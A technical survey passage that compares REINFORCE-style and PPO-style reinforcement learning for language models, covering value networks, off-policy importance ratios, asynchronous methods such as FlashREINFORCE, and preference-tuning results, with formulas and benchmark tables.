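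The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The first two tests are competition mathematics with Python as a tool, and SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software bugs. GRPO and SAO both use 128 completions per batch and the same correction for older completions.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 53.3% | 23.0% |
| One attempt, average of the prompt's last 8 rewards | 79.8% | 55.3% | – |
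| GRPO, eight attempts per prompt | 93.5% | 70.8% | 27.0% |
| SAO, one attempt, value network | 97.3% | 74.8% | 29.8% |

SAO's advantage over GRPO is 3 to 4 points, but it depends on details such as whether the attention layers are frozen. When they were not, SAO's accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped to 90.6%, below GRPO's. SAO's much larger lead over the running-average baseline is weaker evidence for a value network than its size suggests, because training with that baseline barely improved the starting model.

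FlashREINFORCE uses the mean of the current batch as its baseline, which doesn't lag behind the policy as a running average does. With this baseline and no value network, Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 6,000 updates without a collapse. They also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model in the table, for 1,450 updates. At step 800 it averaged 67.1% on three mathematics tests, against 60.3% for their GRPO run with the same number of completions. Learning from single attempts therefore doesn't require a value network. A value network may still improve results, but nobody has yet compared it with the batch mean under the same conditions.

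Hou and colleagues also compared assigning credit per token with assigning it per turn. After 400 steps, the agent scored 89.8% on AIME 2025 with a value for each token, and 85.8% or 87.3% with one value for each turn, depending on how they computed it. By contrast, coarser actions helped PPO in the macro-action experiments on summaries, though those runs used a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95 per action.

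One of their experiments resembles preference tuning. A language model judged short pieces of writing, and the style it rewarded changed twice during training. SAO adapted faster than a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards, because that average still reflected the previous style for a while after each change. They didn't test the mean of the current batch. They also caution that their conclusions may not hold for smaller models, preference tuning without agents, or shorter completions.

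### What a value network learns

A common check on a value network is its explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r - V_\phi)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant. A negative figure means that subtracting the prediction makes the rewards more variable than subtracting a constant would. *EVPO* finds that the sign reliably predicts whether the value network helps or hurts training.

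However, a value network can reach a high figure by distinguishing easy prompts from hard ones, so the figure doesn't prove that the network can assign credit to tokens. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that PPO's value networks capture differences between completions but miss changes in value within a completion, which it calls value flattening. Such a network works like a baseline for the whole completion, which can be computed from the rewards of the prompt's other completions without a second model.

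Even so, a value network does contain real knowledge. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) took a value network from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, froze it, and used its calibrated predictions as the only reward from then on. The policy at first outperformed PPO trained on checked answers, but later lost that gain.

The broadest comparison so far, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that both sides are right under different conditions. It covers more than 1,200 training runs on control tasks, mathematics and computer-terminal agents, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally led with small batches. With larger batches, GRPO often overtook PPO runs that relied heavily on the critic's predictions, and drew level with those that relied on them lightly. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer and more complex tasks. One would expect this pattern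 if larger batches average out the noise in GRPO's estimates but don't remove the bias from PPO's critic.

These results for value networks weaken the general claim that language models don't need PPO's extra components. They do not affect Ahmadian and colleagues' finding for short preference-tuned answers, because none of them comes from tuning a model with a learned reward model of human preferences.

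### Models in memory, and the cost of computing

PPO for preference tuning keeps up to four models loaded: the policy, the value network, the reference model and the reward model. REINFORCE needs only three because it has no value network. This saves a lot of memory, since the value network is trained, and a model in training needs room for gradients and the optimiser's running averages as well as weights. In a common set-up, a trained model takes about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with 2 for a frozen one. If all the models have 7 billion parameters, each trained model takes about 112 gigabytes and each frozen one 14.

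| Method | In training | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO or Vanilla Policy Gradient | Policy, value network | Reference, reward model | 252 GB |
| REINFORCE, RLOO, ReMax or GRPO | Policy | Reference, reward model | 140 GB |
| PPO, checkable reward, no KL penalty | Policy, value network | – | 224 GB |
| REINFORCE, checkable reward, no KL penalty | Policy | – | 112 GB |

The memory saving is 44% in preference tuning and 50% with checkable rewards and no penalty. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, similarly puts it at close to half the run's memory. These totals exclude the memory for processing and generating text, which depends on completion length and batch size. A smaller value network would also reduce the saving.

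Dropping the value network saves computation too. If one forward pass of a completion through a model counts as one unit, a training pass, which also runs backwards through the model, counts as three. REINFORCE uses six units per completion: one to generate it, one each for the reference and reward models, and three to train the policy. PPO uses ten, because the value network needs one unit to make predictions and three to train. With the same computation, REINFORCE can process five completions for every three of PPO's, so the value network has to cut the variance by 40% to make up for the computation it adds. The difference in running time is smaller when generation, which proceeds one token at a time, takes up most of each step.

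Value pretraining adds to the compute PPO needs, although *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a version of SAO that skips the large-scale pretraining and starts the value network from a copy of the policy. A value network can offset some of this compute by making groups of completions unnecessary, as in SAO, but VAPO and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* used both a value network and groups, with 16 and 64 completions per prompt respectively.

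## Learning from completions sampled by an older policy

REINFORCE takes one step on each batch and then discards it, because its gradient formula averages over completions from the current policy. Large training systems rarely meet that condition exactly. Generation is slow, so engineers reuse completions or run generation and training at the same time. As a result, the policy being updated is often slightly newer than the one that generated the completions.

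### How samples become stale

The simplest cause is splitting a batch across several updates. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) divided each batch of completions into four parts and made one update with each, so only the first update used fresh samples. Even one update can matter in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. In the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of the experts activated for the same text were different after each update.

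Asynchronous training makes samples older still, because some machines generate text while others train. The policy lag is the number of updates between generating a completion and training on it. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) point out that a reward can take minutes or hours when it depends on running code, browsing the web or asking a person. Waiting for every reward before the next update would leave expensive hardware idle. Hou and colleagues note that group baselines add to the lag, because a group's finished completions can't be used until its slowest one is done.

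The software that generates completions and the software that trains the model can give the same token slightly different probabilities, even with identical parameters. This happened in the long runs that Li and colleagues studied. Han and Hu attribute the mismatch to using separate programs, one built for fast generation and the other for computing gradients.

Training on an older policy's completions as if they came from the current one can ruin the current policy. Suppose the old policy gave a bad answer probability 0.1 and training has since cut this to 0.001. The answer would appear in one in a thousand fresh completions but still appears in one in ten stale ones, so REINFORCE penalises it a hundred times too often. REINFORCE can also keep pushing the probability down indefinitely, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in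 *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, trained Llama 3 8B without correcting for staleness on school mathematics problems, using 16 solutions per problem from the starting model, rewards of +1 and −1, and no KL penalty. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most outputs had no readable answer.

### One ratio for the whole completion

Let $\mu$ be the policy that generated the completions. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu(y \mid x)$ turns the gradient into an average over the old samples:

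$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, (r - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\rho(y)\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The weight $\rho(y)$ is the importance ratio of the completion. The estimate is unbiased as long as $\mu$ gives positive probability to every completion the current policy can produce. The bad answer above is sampled 100 times as often under $\mu$ as under the current policy, and its weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 exactly corrects for this.

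The difficulty is that this ratio is a product of token ratios:

$$\rho(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If every token in a 1,000-token completion has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000. If every ratio is 0.99, the product is about 0.00004. A single completion with a weight of 21,000 would outweigh all the others in the batch.

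Such a run of ratios on the same side of 1 is unusual, since at any prefix $\rho_t$ averages to 1 over the old policy's choices. The spread is still a problem. If the ratio has standard deviation $s$ at every prefix, its mean square is $1 + s^2$, and multiplying over the tokens gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\rho(y)^2\big] = (1 + s^2)^T$$

Dividing the number of completions by this figure gives a common estimate of how many fresh ones they are worth.

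| Standard deviation of a token's ratio | 50 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.03 | 1.05 | 2.5 | 8,100 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 21,000 | about $10^{43}$ |

A scatter of 1% is harmless at 1,000 tokens, whereas with a scatter of 10%, 21,000 stale completions are worth about one fresh one.

### One ratio for each token

The usual compromise gives each token's score its own ratio:

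$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[(r - b) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_t\Big]$$

These weights stay near 1 however long the completion is. Han and Hu show that the estimate is also unbiased, but for the gradient of a different, surrogate objective. The surrogate measures how much better the current policy's choice of the next token would be than the old policy's if the old policy wrote everything before and after that token. Its gradient equals that of $J$ when $\pi_\theta = \mu$, but the surrogate becomes less accurate as the two policies diverge.

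The two-token example shows the difference. Only AA earns a reward of 1, the old policy chose each token uniformly at random, and training has since raised the probability of A to 0.9 at both positions. The table gives the average gradient for either logit.

| Weights | No baseline | Baseline 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-completion ratio (the true gradient) | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Token ratios | 0.045 | 0.045 |
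| None | 0.025 | 0.125 |

Token ratios understate the gradient because the other token is an A in only half of the old samples, but would be an A in 90% of samples from the current policy. Without ratios, the average gradient also depends on the baseline.

The surrogate's guarantee is relative to the policy that generated the text. Han and Hu warn that if the generating software implements a slightly worse policy than the training software, an update can improve on the generating software's policy and still leave the training software's policy worse than before.

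Zheng and colleagues object more fundamentally to token ratios. They argue that importance weighting requires averaging over many samples, but training draws only one token from each prefix. However, the average is over the whole batch, and the estimate is unbiased for the surrogate even with one draw per prefix. Token ratios could still add noise on long completions, as they also argue.

### What happens to the baseline when the ratios have limits

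Programs rarely use raw ratios. They may truncate a ratio at a maximum, mask the sample by setting its weight to zero if the ratio is outside a range, or clip the ratio at both ends. Each option reduces noise but adds bias. Each also undermines the proof that a baseline adds no bias, because that proof requires the weighted score to average to zero.

In an example with one token, A or B, the probability of A has risen from 0.5 under the older policy to 0.9 under the current one. The ratios are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the scores are 0.1 and −0.9. The weighted scores are therefore 0.18 and −0.18, which cancel on average because the older policy sampled A and B equally often. Truncating ratios at 1 reduces A's weighted score to 0.1, and the average becomes −0.04. If every completion earned a reward of 10 and there were no baseline, the average update would be −0.4, which makes A less probable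 even though A and B are equally good.

With whole-completion ratios, the leave-one-out baseline solves this. Han and Hu prove that the estimate's expected value is then the covariance between the reward and the weighted score, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change a covariance. Using the group mean instead only multiplies this covariance by a constant. The expected value still differs from the true gradient because the ratios are limited.

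With token ratios, subtracting the group's mean reward leaves an extra bias, because the average weighted score depends on the prefix and so differs between completions in the group. Score centering corrects this by subtracting that average at each position. A program can compute the average exactly, since it is a sum over the vocabulary. For whole completions, the corresponding average would be a sum over all possible texts, but subtracting the group mean already makes it unnecessary.

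### Averaged and truncated ratios

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), the method that Zheng and colleagues developed for Alibaba's Qwen models, replaces the product of token ratios with their geometric mean:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

The completion whose ratio was 21,000 now has a weight of 1.01. GSPO clips this weight for the completion as a whole, so either all of its tokens contribute or none do. The limits are 0.9997 and 1.0004, which for a 1,000-token completion correspond to a 26% fall and a 49% rise in the probability of the full text.

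When training started from a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, GSPO was stable and reached higher accuracy than GRPO for the same compute, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. GRPO converged only with a workaround that recorded which experts the old policy had used and forced the new policy to reuse them.

As an importance weight, though, $s(y)$ corrects almost nothing, since it was 1.01 when the correct weight was 21,000. GSPO's benefit more plausibly comes from discarding completions that have drifted. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes a direct test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which one version kept the ratio and the other kept only the clipping. Their training reward curves mostly overlapped.

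*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) lists two drawbacks of GSPO: a shared ratio obscures the credit of individual tokens, and cautious clipping limits can slow learning. The first matters little in whole-completion REINFORCE, where every token has the same advantage. *HISPO* (2026) similarly criticizes GSPO for being unable to distinguish segments within a long chain of reasoning.

CISPO, which MiniMax introduced in 2025 with its M1 model, truncates the token ratios and treats the result as a constant weight on the score. If a token has a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.5, PPO with a limit of 1.2 gives it no gradient, whereas CISPO with the same limit gives it a gradient with weight 1.2. Truncation never removes a token from the gradient entirely, which helps rare tokens whose ratios change quickly. CISPO has the bias that Han and Hu describe unless the program also centres the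 scores. Token ratios are practical at scale. *LlamaRL* (2025) describes a large asynchronous system that combines them with a group-mean baseline.

### Treating successes and failures differently

The uncorrected update is dangerous because it can lower the log-probability of a stale failure without limit. To prevent this, Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR, gives a completion with a negative reward a weight of $\min(\rho(y), 1)$, which shrinks as the completion becomes improbable, until the update stops pushing it down. A completion with a positive reward keeps a weight of 1 however improbable it has become, so the policy can recover it quickly. The drawback is that the update for successes is plain imitation and no longer follows the gradient of expected reward.

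In the school mathematics experiment, TOPR improved quickly and stayed stable. PPO made little progress because most of the data soon fell outside its clipping range, and DPO did better than PPO but worse than TOPR. Training only on successes was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy. Leaving the ratios untruncated worked as well as TOPR at first, apparently because the optimiser capped the size of each gradient. When Le Roux and colleagues loosened that cap a hundredfold and raised the share of failures to 60%, TOPR still improved the model, but the untruncated version made it worse, and malformed solutions rose from 12% before training to 31%.

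Arnal and colleagues use no ratios at all in their method, Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE), and control the effect of failures through the baseline. With a separate logit for each completion, the average update to the logit of $y$ is

$$\mu(y)\,\big(r(y) - b\big) - \pi_\theta(y)\,\big(\bar r_\mu - b\big)$$

where $\bar r_\mu$ is the old policy's average reward. For $b < \bar r_\mu$, training settles where this is zero, at probabilities proportional to $\mu(y)(r(y) - b)$. If that would make some probabilities negative, those answers disappear, and the formula subtracts a constant from the others so that the total is 1.

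Suppose the old policy gives answers X, Y and Z probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and their rewards are 0.6, 1 and 0. The policy's average reward is 0.46.

| Baseline | Final X | Final Y | Final Z | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

Every baseline in the table improves on the old policy, but a baseline of 0.4 eliminates Y, the best answer, and later rounds of sampling can't bring it back. A baseline of 0 keeps Y, and repeating the process makes it dominant. A very low baseline is safe but makes learning slow. With a baseline above 0.46, improvement is no longer guaranteed, and the result can depend on where training began. Arnal and colleagues conclude that a baseline for stale data should be somewhat below the average reward, and they report that experiments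 with Llama 8B and Qwen 3B on reasoning tasks support this.

An independent test in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) gave weaker support. Lowering the baseline for Qwen3-8B-Base raised average accuracy from 46.4% to 48.5% in one setting, but the gains were inconsistent across benchmarks.

Le Roux and colleagues found almost the opposite for TOPR, which did best when failures carried 80% to 90% of the total weight. On a dataset with equal numbers of successes and failures, this requires a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8, well above the average reward of 0. The two findings are compatible because TOPR's ratio reduces a failure's weight as the policy becomes less likely to produce it, so a heavy initial weight is safe. In AsymRE, only a low baseline limits the effect of failures.

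### FlashREINFORCE

FlashREINFORCE, which Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA published in November 2026, combines several of these ideas for asynchronous training. Workers generate one completion per prompt and submit each as soon as it is finished. The learner takes the next $B$ completions, usually 128, subtracts their mean reward, makes one update and discards them:

$$\frac{1}{B} \sum_i m_i\,(r_i - \bar r)\, g_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_t \rho_{i,t}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_{i,t}$$

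Here $\bar r$ is the batch's mean reward, and $g_i$ is the average of the weighted token scores within completion $i$. The token ratios $\rho_{i,t}$ have no limits. Their denominators are the probabilities that the generating software actually used, so the ratios correct for numerical mismatch as well as for the age of the sampling policy. The factor $m_i$ is 1 if the learner accepts the completion and 0 if it rejects it.

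Rejection depends on how far the policy has drifted on the tokens in the completion. For a token whose probability was $p$ at generation and is now $q$, the drift is

$$d = p \log \frac{p}{q} + (1 - p) \log \frac{1 - p}{1 - q}$$

The learner averages $d$ over the completion and rejects the whole completion if the average exceeds a threshold $\delta$. If a token's probability changes from 0.50 to 0.60, $d$ is about 0.02, but if it changes from 0.001 to 0.002, $d$ is only about 0.0003, although the ratio is larger. Earlier methods masked completions by the product of the token ratios or by the largest drift at any position. Both measures tend to grow with length, so they reject long completions more often. In earlier runs, Hu and colleagues also tried limits of 0.999 and 1.001 on the geometric-mean ratio that GSPO uses, but these rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed.

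They motivate the rule with a bound on the gap between the surrogate and the true objective, which grows with the drift accumulated over a completion. The bound is too loose to guarantee anything here, so the case for the rule is empirical. At the average drift in their long run, about 0.0007 per token, the bound allows an error of 700 times the largest possible advantage for a 1,000-token completion.

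The 6,000-update run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a policy lag of about four. Average accuracy on the AIME 2024 and 2025 competitions rose from 21.7% to 33.7%, and completions became shorter.

To measure the effect of giving up groups, Hu and colleagues repeated the run with 32 prompts and four completions each instead of 128 prompts with one each, subtracting the group mean and keeping everything else the same. Over 30 paired evaluations, the single-completion version was ahead by 0.43 percentage points on average, but behind by 0.22 over the last seven. Both gaps are smaller than the usual change from one checkpoint to the next. The starting model solved each training problem between 20% and 80% of the time, which limits how far the batch mean can initially be from a prompt's own average. Prompts with more widely varying rewards would be a harder test.

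Each ablation changed one part of the method, except that the ALFWorld run removed two parts together. (ALFWorld is a set of household tasks in a text-based environment.)

| Change | Measure | FlashREINFORCE | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn only from successes | Accuracy, mathematics with Python | 36.2% | 9.8% |
| Average over all tokens in the batch | Completions cut off at the length limit | 17.2% | 45.3% |
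| Reject drifted tokens, not completions | Accuracy, AMC competition | 53.1% | 26.3% |
| No rejection | Accuracy, AIME | 33.7% | 30.6% |
| No rejection and no ratios | ALFWorld success, familiar / new tasks | 81.0% / 77.6% | 35.0% / 27.6% |
| Four updates per collected batch | Accuracy, three mathematics tests | 28.5% | 26.8% |

The model that learned only from successes stopped using Python. In the second row, both versions continued from the same checkpoint, where 18.8% of completions were already being cut off. After about 150 updates with the token average, typical length had grown from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens. The reward had barely changed, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

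When only single tokens were rejected, training worked for a while but collapsed by step 1,237. A rejected token stops contributing its score, but it remains in the prefix of every later token, so the rest of the completion is as stale as before. Removing rejection altogether made a difference only late in training, when accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates. The benefit of rejection is less clear on the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B at a lag of eight, where the two versions with rejection averaged 66.5% and 64.7% after 1,000 updates and the version without it averaged 64.0%.

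FlashREINFORCE also did better than published results from synchronous training. On five mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 38.0%, compared with 36.3% for GRPO, using half as many completions. On ALFWorld, it succeeded in 98.3% of familiar tasks and 96.5% of new ones, compared with 90.5% and 86.3% for the best published method. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the controlled run because the training software differed as well as the algorithms.

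### Asynchronous preference tuning

The rewards in the FlashREINFORCE experiments come from programs that check mathematics answers and agent tasks. None comes from human preferences or from a reward model trained on them. The same is true of the TOPR experiments.

Noukhovitch and colleagues studied preference tuning in *Asynchronous RLHF*, first released in 2024. Le Roux and colleagues cite that work as evidence that DPO is well suited to stale samples, and they found the same in their own mathematics experiments. These results don't show how REINFORCE with a batch or group baseline would behave on stale preference data. Rewards from a learned model vary far more between prompts than a success rate limited to 20–80%, so FlashREINFORCE's batch mean might be a noisier baseline for preference data.

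The exact whole-completion correction is more practical in preference tuning because the answers are often short. If the token ratios have a standard deviation of 10%, the correction reduces the effective sample size to about 60% of the actual number of completions at 50 tokens each, and to less than 1% at 500 tokens. No correction may be needed when the policy has changed as little as in Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO runs, which did as well without the ratio.

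The KL penalty may help as well. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask when an update on old samples leaves the best policy unchanged. Without a KL penalty, they prove, it has to use whole-completion ratios, at least up to a constant factor. With a penalty there is an alternative that needs no ratios, because the policy that maximises the penalised objective gives every completion of a prompt the same penalised reward:

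$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad r(x, y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) = \text{constant}$$

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy gives them probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, and both penalised rewards equal 0.62. Subtracting the group mean then makes every completion's advantage zero, whichever policy sampled it. Away from the optimum, the update reduces the variance of the penalised reward across the old samples, so its direction is still sensible even though it isn't the gradient of $J$.

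This works only if the penalty is part of the reward, is computed with the current policy's probabilities, and is included in the baseline. Whole-completion REINFORCE with a group mean meets all three conditions. A program that adds the KL penalty to the loss separately, or leaves it out as most reasoning runs do, loses the property. Cao and colleagues' guarantee for a finite dataset also requires the old samples to cover the completions of every policy under consideration, which is hard to achieve for text. They show that if the baseline is shifted, as in AsymRE, the samples need to cover only the completions of one good policy.

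## REINFORCE and PPO compared on preference tasks

Most direct comparisons of REINFORCE and PPO on human preferences date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old. Nearly all favour REINFORCE with a good baseline, but its lead in win rate ranges from 3 to 32 percentage points. Much of that variation comes from differences in how well PPO worked in each study.

### Summaries and dialogue with 7-billion-parameter models

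Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and to answer users in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) dialogues. They repeated the dialogue experiment with Llama-7B. In each setting, all the reinforcement-learning methods used the same reward model. The trained models then answered 1,000 held-out prompts, and GPT-4 compared each answer with the dataset's reference summary or, for dialogue, with the answer that people had preferred.

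The comparison includes DPO, which fits the policy directly to pairs of a preferred completion $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)$$

The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
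|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four completions per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two completions per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla Policy Gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO with four completions beats PPO by 10 to 32 points, and Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that preference tuning doesn't need to model partial completions. But the methods between PPO and RLOO differ in several ways, so it helps to look at how much of the lead comes from each step.

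| Step | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO to Vanilla Policy Gradient | +2.8 | +7.2 | +20.3 |
| Vanilla Policy Gradient to REINFORCE | +0.3 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| REINFORCE to RLOO with two completions | +3.5 | +9.7 | +6.9 |
| Two completions to four | +3.7 | −3.9 | +1.9 |

Vanilla Policy Gradient is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping or importance ratio. It still treats each token as an action and learns a baseline for each prefix. On dialogue with Llama, the change from PPO to Vanilla Policy Gradient accounts for most of REINFORCE's lead over PPO.

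Only the second step changes the action from a token to the whole completion, and it gains at most 3 points. With 1,000 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2 points, so none of the three gains is clearly more than noise. The step also replaces the baseline, a learned value for each prefix, with one average of all past rewards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of treating the completion as one action. The result suggests that the learned prefix values were of little use here, since they did no better than this crude average.

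The methods differed more in fluency. On dialogue with Llama, Ahmadian and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, on the answers people had preferred. Perplexity was 27.2 for REINFORCE, 39.0 for Vanilla Policy Gradient and 40.4 for PPO. The rewards of REINFORCE's answers also had 27% less variance than those of Vanilla Policy Gradient's answers.

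The third step adds a baseline for each prompt but also doubles the number of completions per prompt, so RLOO had more data per update. In the last step, the number of completions doubled again, and the win rate on dialogue with Pythia fell by 3.9 points. More completions shouldn't make the policy worse, so the drop is probably due to variation between runs. It is larger than any gain in the second step, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs with different random seeds.

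PPO's result on dialogue with Llama is especially doubtful. GPT-4 judged which answer was more helpful, and PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, which was probably too short to win often. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO, $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, and chose the lower one. An even lower rate might have worked better, since $10^{-7}$ was sometimes the best rate for PPO in later studies that tried it.

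They had no human evaluation, and they say that they did not study over-optimisation of the reward model.

### Smaller gaps between ReMax, RLOO and PPO

PPO did much better in the ReMax study (ICML 2024). Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the same dialogue dataset, using 20% of it for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers to 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, with those of the supervised model. ReMax won 81.4% of comparisons, PPO 78.3% and DPO 68.3%.

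The 3-point difference between ReMax and PPO is about one and a half standard errors, and the two reached comparable rewards. Li and colleagues gave both the same learning rate and KL coefficient, and describe tuning only DPO's $\beta$. They used three random seeds and saw no significant difference between them. ReMax had a clearer advantage in speed, taking 1.8 hours for one pass through the data on four GPUs, compared with 2.9 hours for PPO.

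REINFORCE without a baseline didn't diverge on the same Llama model, though it had on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Its reward stayed below ReMax's, and its gradient norm and KL divergence fluctuated. Li and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. The good results for "REINFORCE" in this literature all come from versions that subtract something from the reward, with one partial exception from 2025.

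Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) describes an independent implementation of RLOO for the TL;DR task. Its starting models and reward models came from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work. With two completions per prompt, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model won 78.7% of comparisons with the reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4. A 1-billion-parameter model won 40.1%, up from 21.3% before reinforcement learning. Hugging Face reports that RLOO's win rates were competitive with PPO's and that it trained two to three times faster.

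In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, RLOO with two completions reached 74.2% on this task with a Pythia model of the same size. The two implementations of RLOO differ by 4.5 points, more than the 3.1 points between REINFORCE and PPO in those experiments. Differences in code, starting model and reward model can therefore matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

The Hugging Face result came despite a numerical fault. The program used a low-precision number format, which widened the mismatch between token probabilities at generation and in training, and it applied PPO's clipping to the ratio for the whole completion. As a result, 20–40% of each batch contributed no gradient, against about 3% for PPO with token ratios. (The published example overstates the problem. It gives a ratio of 12.19 for one completion, but compares the sum of ten log-probabilities with a sum of nine. Over the nine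 tokens in common, the ratio is about 0.98.)

### A wide gap at 70 billion parameters

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the largest model in these comparisons. For REINFORCE, they used the whole-completion KL penalty and a leave-one-out baseline with four completions per prompt. They ran PPO in two rounds, starting the second from the best model of the first.

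| Method | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO, best of three variants | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

REINFORCE scored almost 14 points higher than PPO on AlpacaEval 2, a gap of more than five standard errors, and 26 points higher on Arena-Hard. Its answers were several hundred tokens long, so this result extends the evidence well beyond the short answers in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments.

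Whether the estimator caused the gap is less clear. This PPO run barely improved the model on Arena-Hard, where its 3-point gain is within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues did search widely for PPO settings, with a grid of 75 combinations of learning rate, KL coefficient and batch size, compared with eight combinations of learning rate and KL coefficient for REINFORCE. They describe PPO as unstable and chose checkpoints from steps 26 and 40 of the two rounds.

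They suggest that errors in PPO's value network biased its advantages. These errors may have come from initialising the network from the reward model, which Yuan and colleagues later blamed for failures in long reasoning. But thirty warm-up steps for the value network may have limited the damage, and PPO's answers didn't shrink the way they did in Yuan's experiments. The search didn't cover the value network's learning or PPO's $\lambda$.

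Wang and colleagues also report that REINFORCE sampled four times as many responses per step as PPO, although the batch sizes they list imply a ratio of two at most. Total computing time was similar, at 64 node-hours for REINFORCE and 50 for PPO.

The reward model shows why REINFORCE needs a baseline. Its rewards on a set of test answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the preferred or the rejected answer in its pair.

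### Equal numbers of settings in 2025

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) gave each algorithm the same computing budget to address uneven tuning. They started from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and tried three values for each of three settings per algorithm. The study took more than 3,500 training runs. They used reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters to compare each trained model with its starting point on 200 prompts. The table gives win rates in per cent.

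| Method | TL;DR, 2B judge | HH, 2B judge | TL;DR, 7B judge | HH, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54 | 57 | 58 | 59 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 60 | 62 | 64 | 67 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66 | 64 | 69 | 69 |
| GRPO | 65 | 63 | 75 | 68 |
| DPO with freshly sampled pairs | 62 | 67 | 69 | 69 |

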